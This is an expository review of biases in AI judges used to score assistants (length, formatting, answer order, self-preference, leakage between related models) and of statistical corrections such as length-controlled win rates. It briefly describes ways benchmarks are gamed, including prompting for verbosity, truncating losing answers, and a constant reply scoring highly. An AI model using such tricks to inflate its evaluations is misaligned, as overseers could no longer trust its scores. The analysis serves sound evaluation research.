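In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that an answer with five points had ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). All three judges rated two identical answers as a tie.

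This padding is crude, and a careful reader would mark it down. GPT-4's good result shows that it could spot plain repetition. The result is weaker evidence of how GPT-4 handles the wordiness that assistants usually produce, where each extra sentence is new but adds little.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used subtler padding. In each of 50 pairs, one answer elaborated on the other's content without adding facts and was about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly favored the shorter answer, but with 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so these two may have no length preference.

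A judge might favour long answers because they are usually more complete. To check whether the judges could recognise completeness, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models could therefore detect missing content, but they also favoured answers with extra words that added no content.

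An earlier version of this analysis scored the verdicts by the answers' position instead of by which answer was longer. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so the scores mixed length bias with position bias. A team building its own test could easily make the same mistake.

Studies of unedited model answers seem to contradict each other. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that length bias had become much less of a practical concern since 2023. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did. The difference was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 percentage points.

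The measures use different baselines. The correlation has no human reference and is zero when knowing which answer is longer doesn't help predict which one the judge chose. PRIMEAPE's measure subtracts people's own preference for longer answers, so it is zero when the judge and people prefer longer answers to the same degree.

A correlation near zero would be surprising in a good judge. The MT-Bench answers come from models as different as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. If the better answers tend to be longer, a judge that picks the better answer will often pick the longer one, even if length does not affect its verdicts. PRIMEAPE's annotators favoured the longer answer about 60% of the time (counting a tie as half). A judge that did the same would show a correlation of roughly 0.2 between its verdict and which answer was longer, about 20 times the largest value Norman and colleagues reported.

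The near-zero values may mean that length and quality are unrelated in the MT-Bench answers, or that all 21 judges mark long answers down by just enough to cancel the relationship. A more ordinary possibility is that the calculation hid any preference for length. The judges saw every pair in both orders. If the software computed the length difference once per pair but recorded each verdict as "first" or "second", the two orders would cancel, and even a judge that always chose the longer answer would score zero. The published definition does not specify how the two orders entered the calculation. The reported values are also smaller than the 0.01 to 0.02 that chance alone would typically produce with this many comparisons, so they are weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

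Results for judges that appear in more than one study give the same impression:

| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Lean towards longer answers, compared with people | Bias score on padded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.010 | +11.3 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +9.9 points | +0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | +6.6 points | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +2.8 points | +0.40 |

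Llama has one of the lowest correlations of the 21 judges and clearly prefers longer answers on both other measures. The order of Claude and Gemini reverses depending on whether the test uses padded or natural answers. These results may be consistent, because long natural answers, unlike padded ones, usually contain more content.

PRIMEAPE's figures have a weakness too, because judges call far fewer ties than people do, and this difference alone can look like length bias. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 40% of pairs, prefer the shorter in 20% and call the rest ties. If each tie counts as half a win, people favour the longer answer 60% of the time. A judge that had the same two-to-one preference but never called a tie would favour it 67% of the time.

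For judgments of overall quality, where people called ties in only 13.8% of pairs, this effect could account for about three points. Ties might therefore explain most of the average judge's 3.2-point lean on overall quality, but GPT-4o-mini's 10.2-point lean is too large for them to explain. The average lean also grew with the difference in length, from zero when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that content varies along with length in these pairs, so the extra words may not be the cause of the lean.

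The lean also varies by language. It was 8.9 points in Norwegian and Spanish but slightly negative in Hindi, where the annotators themselves were especially fond of long answers. These differences may come partly from the answers, since different models wrote the English and non-English ones.

No change to the judging procedure has reliably removed length bias. Soumik compared nine setups, including step-by-step reasoning, a scoring rubric and votes from several calls, and none of them reduced it for every judge. Developers can also exploit the bias easily. Dubois and colleagues found that prompting a model to be more verbose was enough to raise its win rate on AlpacaEval. The alternative to changing the procedure is to correct the win rate afterwards. A team can check whether it needs to do so by having its judge compare some of the assistant's answers with padded copies.

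### Style

Style covers both tone and formatting. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how changing the tone, wording or factual accuracy of the same answers affected their score in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They used the answers their top-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B, gave to the Arena-Hard prompts. For each test, they altered every answer in one way, had GPT-4o-mini judge the altered set against the usual baseline, and measured how much of the original score the set lost.

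For the factual test, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for instance from "always" to "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other edits, with instructions not to change the factual claims. The last column below shows how each loss would affect a model that started with a win rate of 50%.

| Change made to every answer | Share of score lost | A 50% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
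| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% | 46% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5% |
| As short as possible | 63% | 18.5% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% | 2% |

An assistant that made an important error in every answer would therefore have kept most of its score, with its win rate falling from 50% to 43.5%. This is the most worrying result in the experiment. The errors would be hard to notice from the win rate alone, since a drop of that size could have many causes.

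The comparison with sarcasm is less telling, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one. People would also dislike an obnoxious assistant, and without human votes on the altered answers, the experiment can't show that the judge penalized sarcasm too much. Compression is also a doubtful case, because an answer compressed as far as possible may be harder to follow even if it keeps every fact.

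The loss for errors may be small because GPT-4o-mini noticed them but gave them little weight, or because it missed them. It seems likely that it missed the error in many of the answers. On JudgeBench, where every pair contains one wrong answer, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini picked the right one only 67.6% of the time. The best judges of 2026 would probably catch more of the errors, so the 13% figure shouldn't be generalized to all AI judges.

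Feuer and colleagues also asked each judge to rate five qualities of the answers in addition to giving an overall verdict. Across the models compared, the ratings' correlations with the overall score, averaged over four judges, were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The researchers concluded that judges weight style above substance.

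But a correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high. The judge gave its overall verdict and its five ratings together, so it may have chosen a winner first and then filled in the ratings to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correlation therefore can't show whether style drove the verdict or the verdict drove the style rating.

The judge did not copy its verdict into every rating, since that would put the correlations for all five qualities near 1, and the correlation for conciseness is 0.114. Copying could still explain the result for style. Length, errors and dangerous advice are fairly definite, but "better style" is vague enough that a judge might just name the answer it already preferred.

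PRIMEAPE tested whether asking for all the ratings at once matters by having judges assess five qualities either in one call or in five separate ones. Separating the calls lowered agreement with people by 0.2 points without written explanations and by 3.0 points with them, on a measure that weights the three possible verdicts equally. Asking for all the ratings together therefore didn't make them less accurate on average, but a halo effect could still make the ratings move together without changing their average accuracy. A direct test would ask for the style rating and the overall verdict in separate calls and check whether their correlation stays near 0.999. Until someone runs that test, the altered answers are much better evidence of style bias than the correlation.

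Formatting is easier to test, since the same content can appear with or without headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik's set of 375 controlled pairs includes answers in both forms and varies which form comes first. A score of 1 would mean the judge always preferred the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Every judge's formatting score was larger than its scores for length and position bias, except for Llama, whose length score was 0.44.

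Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With only 30 pairs, 73% is hard to distinguish from the human average, but 97% is not, so at least some of these judges chose formatted answers far more often than the two people did.

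This could easily affect a comparison between two versions of an assistant. Post-training often changes how much a model formats its answers, and a version that uses more bullet points could gain several points of win rate with no other improvement.

Having the judge reason step by step reduced the formatting bias, but not by much (from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude). Soumik recommends removing the formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, though neither was among the nine setups in the study. Removing it takes little effort, and a team can check the effect by judging the same answers with and without formatting. If the winner changes, the formatting probably decided the result. Judging the stripped version would be unfair to answers that need a table or a block of code.

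### Answer order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to AI judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%.

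Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs, but in only 11.2% after the researchers renamed the two assistants. Its bias had apparently been more towards the name "Assistant A" than towards the first position.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, as MT-Bench does. To see how this affects a win rate, suppose that the judge's verdict doesn't depend on order for 70% of prompts, and that the new version of an assistant wins 60% of those. On the other 30%, the judge always picks the first answer.

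- If the new version always comes first, its win rate is 0.70 × 60% + 30% = 72%.
- If it always comes second, its win rate is 0.70 × 60% = 42%.
- If the team swaps the answers and counts each tie as half a win, it is 0.70 × 60% + 15% = 57%.

Judging each pair in both orders removes the unfair advantage of position, but it gives no clear winner on the 30% of prompts where the verdict changed with the order, and these pull the win rate towards 50%. A team could instead randomise the order of each pair, as AlpacaEval does. This gives the same result on average with half as many judge calls, but with more random error.

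Soumik found that swapping the answer order lowered judges' scores on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76%. Most of this loss probably comes from the scoring rule. No pair in LLMBar has a tie as its correct label, so a judge gets no credit when its verdict changes with the order, whereas a single call would be right about half the time. Giving half a point for each tie, as a win rate does, should remove most of the loss. Soumik's advice to avoid swapping on such data makes sense for a team that needs a verdict on every pair, but not for one that only wants a win rate.

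In the 2026 results, position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%, and the difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They also counted how often the verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. On MT-Bench, it changed in 3.5% of pairs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

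A judge can have almost no position bias on average and still change its verdict often when the answer order is swapped. MiniMax M2.7's rate of choosing the first answer was only two points from an even split, but it changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. Its errors favored the first answer about as often as the second, so they cancelled out on average. Such a judge adds noise but little position bias to a win rate over hundreds of prompts, though its individual verdicts are about as unreliable as Qwen's.

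In PRIMEAPE, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped ranged from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the biased judges favoured the first answer, but GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. The average bias was about three times as strong in English as in Hindi, so a team can't assume that a check in one language will hold in another.

Soumik, by contrast, calls position bias negligible, with scores of 0.04 or less for all five judges, and suggests that better training has reduced it. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which the judges of 2023 also called ties. Position bias appears when two answers are close in quality but not identical, as they usually are when a team compares two versions of one assistant.

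Better prompts can reduce the effect of answer order even before swapping. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but it also made each judgment four times as expensive, and the researchers weren't sure whether the examples had introduced new biases. In Soumik's study, a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric cut Claude Sonnet 4's share of ties after swapping from 32.8% to 12.5%. The model also agreed with people more often on MT-Bench than with swapping alone (69.5% against 58.8%), so the extra decisions were mostly good.

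### Self-preference

A judge model shows self-preference only if it chooses its own answers more often than their quality justifies. If GPT-4's answers really are better than another model's on 90% of prompts, a fair judge should choose them 90% of the time, even if that judge is GPT-4.

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that AI judges and people gave to models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the researchers drew no conclusion about whether self-preference existed. Later writers have often cited the two figures with less caution.

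One way to improve on this is to use questions where it is known which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's votes accordingly:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is better. The first term covers votes for its own worse answers and the second covers failures to vote for its own better answers, so the two can cancel. With a = 0.8, u = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the total bias is only 0.02, even though the judge picks its own answer half the time when that answer is worse. The researchers therefore concentrated on u.

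A high u still doesn't prove that the judge favours itself. By definition, these are questions that the judge answered badly, so it may also fail to identify the correct answer when comparing two responses. It would then make the same mistake with another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer more often than for the replacement, authorship might explain the difference.

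On MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered incorrectly, it gave its own answer an average probability of 62% of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from its difficulty with the questions, but a gap of 19 points remained.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. The control could explain all but 10.4% of the self-preference they measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The effect reversed when GPT-4 judged news summaries, with GPT-4 voting for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own inferior ones. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference.

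The control isn't perfect, because two wrong answers may not be equally persuasive. The researchers checked that the judges and the models standing in for them had similar overall win rates, which helps but doesn't guarantee a fair match on every question. The control could also subtract too much if the other model is closely related to the judge, because the judge may favour that model's answers as well, and the control will count this as ordinary error. The judges in the study are mostly from 2024 or earlier, so the 10.4% figure may not apply to current ones.

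Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference using pairs of answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a vote for the model's own answer only if the model chose it both times.

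LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs. The baseline was how often the judge chose an answer designated in advance when both answers came from other models. For LongCat this was 43.4%, so its self-preference score was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured the other model, and three were close to neutral.

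More capable judges weren't fairer. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference was large. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, and four favoured others by at least as much. LongCat was the best at spotting large differences and also had the strongest self-preference.

These scores probably include general preferences, such as one for long answers, as well as self-preference. Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, but it can't, because nothing distinguishes the designated answer from the other one in the pair. Whatever the judge's preferences, over many pairs it will pick the designated answer in about half of the cases where it chooses consistently, so the baseline measures how often it chooses consistently. A judge that favors bullet points and also uses a lot of them will score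 as self-preferring, even though it would favor the same answer whoever wrote it.

A judge that favours its own style will inflate its own win rate whether or not it recognises its own work, so the distinction may not matter much to a team choosing a judge. It matters more for finding a remedy, since removing formatting would help with a preference for bullet points but not with self-recognition.

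The two studies' results are compatible. A judge's votes for its own wrong answers are mostly ordinary mistakes, but when two answers are of similar quality, some judges still strongly favour their own while others favour the other model's. Neither study found that self-preference disappears as models improve. A single correction for all judges would therefore be wrong for most of them, and in the wrong direction for many.

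Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy on four models with strong self-preference. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these choices decided the winner. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, where it fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been under 20%. Asking the judge to reason step by step helped less and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also got inconsistent results from step-by-step reasoning, which increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

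### Preference leakage between related models

The simplest precaution against self-preference is never to let a model judge its own answers. But a judge may also favour related models, such as those from the same company or those trained on its answers. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is a particular risk in post-training, because teams often use the same strong commercial model to write their example answers and to act as the judge.

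Some of the most recent evidence comes from PRIMEAPE, in which Mikhailov and colleagues examined 12 pairs, each consisting of a judge and either the same model or one from its family. For each pair, they calculated how much more often the judge preferred that model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges. If every judge overrates a model, perhaps because it formats its answers neatly, the subtraction removes that shared bias and leaves only the related judge's additional preference.

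In nine of the 12 combinations, the judge favoured the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest preference was GPT-5's for answers from GPT-4, which is more than two years older. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. A preference of this size could decide a comparison between two nearly equal assistants if one of them is related to the judge.

However, a judge's model family didn't reliably predict which answers it favoured. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. Judges from the same family also agreed with each other no more often than unrelated judges did. Perhaps each judge favours a particular style of writing, which only some models in its family share. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety, which fits this explanation, because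 style matters most where the criterion is most subjective.

The experiment covers models from the same family, but not models from different companies where one has learned from the other's answers. The second case is harder to avoid because developers don't always disclose where their training data came from. But a team knows what its own assistant learned from, so it can choose a judge from a different company. If it has to use a related judge, it can copy PRIMEAPE's method on a small scale, by having people and a few unrelated judges assess the same pairs and checking whether the related judge's verdicts differ from theirs.

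A panel of judges from several companies would also dilute the bias of any one model family, but it would help less with biases the judges share. When one of the five best judges in PRIMEAPE disagreed with the human verdict, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best of them alone. Ten of the 12 judges favoured longer answers more than people did, and adding more judges like them to a panel would not remove that preference.

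## Statistical corrections for length, style and judge error

Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Both runs used the same 805 instructions and the same opponent, GPT-4 Turbo with no request about length. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate substantially by prompting it for more detail.

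Changing the judging procedure doesn't reliably remove length bias, so researchers also correct the win rate afterwards. Some corrections estimate the effect of a specific feature, such as length or formatting, and subtract it. Others use a small sample with human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong for any reason, then adjust the win rate.

### Length-controlled win rates

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues use a logistic regression, which adds up several influences and converts the sum into a probability:

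P(judge prefers m) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- model term = θ_m − θ_b
- length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)
- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here logistic(t) is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so a sum of 0 gives 50%. With only the model term, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers, scaled by the coefficient φ. The tanh function limits this term's measure of the difference to between −1 and 1, so increasing an already large difference adds little. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some prompts than others, and γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

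Software then finds the values that best reproduce the judge's recorded preferences. It estimates the instruction difficulties once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fits the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. To get the corrected win rate, the software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability of a win for each instruction and averages the results.

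Suppose that on one prompt the instruction term is 0, the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.6, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 ≈ 0.46. The sum is 0.26, which gives a raw win probability of about 56%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the probability is 45%, so the tested model was ahead only because its answer was longer.

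The corrected figure keeps the symmetry of a raw win rate, so a model compared with itself still gets 50%.

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because nearly all the losses now involved very short answers, the regression attributed them to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, almost ten points above the raw rate, for a constant reply unrelated to the instructions.

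### How much the length correction helped

For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction shrank the effect of the two prompts from 41 points to about 10. It did less for some other models:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise and detailed | Length-controlled, concise and detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% and 64.3% | 41.9% and 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% and 24.6% | 23.0% and 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% and 24.4% | 18.2% and 30.3% |
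| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% and 12.8% | 15.8% and 22.0% |

After the length correction, Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from being wordy, down from 15. GPT-3.5's gain grew slightly in points but shrank in proportion to its scores. When asked for detail, Claude 2.1 scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answering normally (30.3% against 30.2%), so a developer could still raise a model's rank on the corrected leaderboard by asking it for longer answers.

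It's unclear how small these gaps should be. A model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful, and then a fair judge should prefer its longer answer. Without human votes on the concise and detailed answers, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap is bias and how much is quality.

The correction reordered the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral trained with preference optimisation, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest falls were among open models trained this way. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers, perhaps unintentionally.

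The main evidence that the new order is better is that it matches Arena more closely. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the typical gap between a model's two ranks fell from about four places to about two. The bootstrap p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the improvement is likely but not certain. A simpler correction, which divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference, reached 0.96. The 0.02 difference between the two corrections is very weak evidence that one is better, since even the 0.04 gain was borderline with 38 models.

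The rise in agreement suggests that GPT-4's judgments favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did. If voters had favoured length as strongly, removing its effect would have reduced the agreement. But voters might also have favoured length, and Arena's scores at the time were not corrected for it.

### Style control on Arena

Arena's researchers tested this a few months later, in an article that LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, posted on 28 August. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The probability that a voter prefers A to B becomes:

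P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

Each β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The leaderboard ranks models by β alone, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero, as AlpacaEval does with length.

Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena divides the length difference by the combined length of both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Arena also fits one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each. Fitting a shared effect uses far more data, but it means assuming that voters value an extra paragraph equally whichever model wrote it.

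Length had a far larger effect than the formatting features. After correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the then-leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Length and formatting had therefore affected people's rankings too, which makes Arena's uncorrected scores a weaker standard for AI judges.

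In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had interrupted to show two competing answers. People in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to. To correct for these new biases, Arena added a term for each to the fit on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

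Style effects also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena found different effects for answers based on web search, and it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit as the default for its search leaderboard while it studied them. A team that uses a length coefficient from general chat to correct results on legal summaries, for example, could easily make those results less accurate.

The raw Arena score is more relevant than the corrected one for predicting which answers users will choose, because their liking for headings and detail affects their choices. The corrected score is better for comparing what the answers contain, provided the length and formatting add nothing.

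Either way, the score still reflects voters' other tastes. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena complained that Meta hadn't made clear that it had customised a Llama 4 entry for human preference. Tone, flattery and confidence can all win votes, and none is among the four features. An AI judge that matches Arena more closely may simply have come to favour the same qualities. The same concern applies to the automatic rankings that Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* in July 2026, which come from reward models based on millions of its users' preferences.

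### Matching lengths instead of modelling them

Regression estimates the win rate at equal lengths, even when the data contain few such pairs. If a new version of an assistant always writes twice as much as the baseline, no comparison shows how the two do at equal length, so the length-controlled win rate depends on the curve assumed for the effect of length. The model and length terms are also hard to separate in that case, because the new version's response is longer on every prompt.

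*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) controls for length without the prediction. Its method, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length interval, so the judge's preferences need no adjustment afterwards.

Matching answers by length requires reference answers at several lengths that are equally good for their length. If the baseline model pads its long answers, wordy models are compared against weaker references. Wider length intervals also make the matching less exact. But a team can check the main assumption, that the reference answers are of even quality, by reading them, while a regression coefficient is harder to check.

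Hu and colleagues also propose an explanation for why length affects verdicts. They split the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and depends on length. In their experiments, length affected the win rate through information mass. On this account, judges favour long answers at least partly because those answers contain more information, which is not obviously a mistake.

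### When length is a sign of quality

A correction for length assumes that longer answers aren't better for other reasons. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that step-by-step answers to reasoning problems are both longer and more likely to be right. Their data come from ordinary use, where nobody assigned lengths at random, so the regression can't separate the value of the reasoning from the appeal of the extra words. The correction would therefore penalise a model for reasoning step by step.

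Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons among a fixed collection of answers cannot separate a judge's bias toward length from the quality of the answers, because each answer has only one quality and one length. A judge that rewards length when the long answers are mediocre can give exactly the same verdicts as one that ignores length when the long answers are good, however many comparisons are made. In 48 sets of real judgments, the data carried no information about how much of the judge's preference was due to length and how much to quality, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. The software still produces a corrected score, but only because it assumes in advance that quality and length are unrelated.

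The strict version of this proof does not apply to AlpacaEval and Arena. They estimate one strength per model, and each model writes answers of many different lengths, so they can measure whether a model wins more often on the prompts where it wrote more. But estimating bias from that pattern requires assuming that a model's longer answers aren't also its better ones, which is false in the reasoning example.

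How well the assumption holds depends on the material. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge response pairs from LLMBar. On one group of pairs built to mislead judges, correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86%, and on another from 63% to 80%. On ordinary pairs, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%. The correction was fitted to the correct labels, so these results show what is possible when the effect of length is known.

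On real summaries rated by humans, where longer summaries tended to be better, a length correction that used no labels reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%. A similar loss on Nectar, a collection of ranked chat answers, is weaker evidence because GPT-4 ranked the answers and may have rewarded length itself. In simulations, the correction helped when quality and length were nearly unrelated, but hurt when their correlation exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

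The correction's effect also depends on the judge. On answers whose true quality the researchers controlled, five cheap judges identified the best answers 20 to 32 percentage points more often with the correction. Most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had already found all the best answers, so the correction could not improve their results. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred brevity, the correction lowered the success rate from 93% to 87%. The stronger judges were each tested on only one to three sets of answers, so their perfect results are weak evidence that they have no length bias.

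There are two ways to replace the assumption with evidence. One is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. Any consistent preference must then come from the length, so this measures the bias directly. The other is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more labels, this test never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 labels it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

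### Correcting for the judge's error rate

These methods correct only for the features that researchers specify. A judge may also favour a cheerful tone or overlook factual errors, and its agreement rate doesn't show how much these faults distort the win rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85% agreement can produce a win rate up to 15 points too high or too low, depending on which comparisons it gets wrong.

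Human labels on a sample of the pairs make it possible to correct the judge's overall win rate without knowing what causes its errors. Rogan and Gladen published the simplest formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula uses two numbers from the labelled sample: q_1, the share of true wins that the judge calls wins, and q_0, the share of true losses that it calls losses.

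As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed win rate p mixes correctly recognised wins with losses that the judge mistook for wins. If the true win rate is θ, then:

p = q_1 × θ + (1 − q_0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1)

If the judge reports a 60% win rate for the new version of an assistant, and the labels show that the judge correctly identifies 90% of true wins and 80% of true losses, the corrected win rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%. As a check, if the new version truly wins on 57 of 100 prompts, the judge identifies about 51 of those wins and mistakes about 9 of the 43 losses for wins, which gives a total of about 60.

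With these error rates, an observed win rate of 55% corresponds to a true rate of 50%, so an observed 53% would mean the new version is slightly worse. Above a true win rate of 67%, the bias reverses and the observed rate is too low.

If a team instead compares both versions with a third model and applies the same error rates to both, the formula widens the gap between the versions but cannot change which is ahead. Correcting the order requires separate error rates, and therefore separate labels, for each version.

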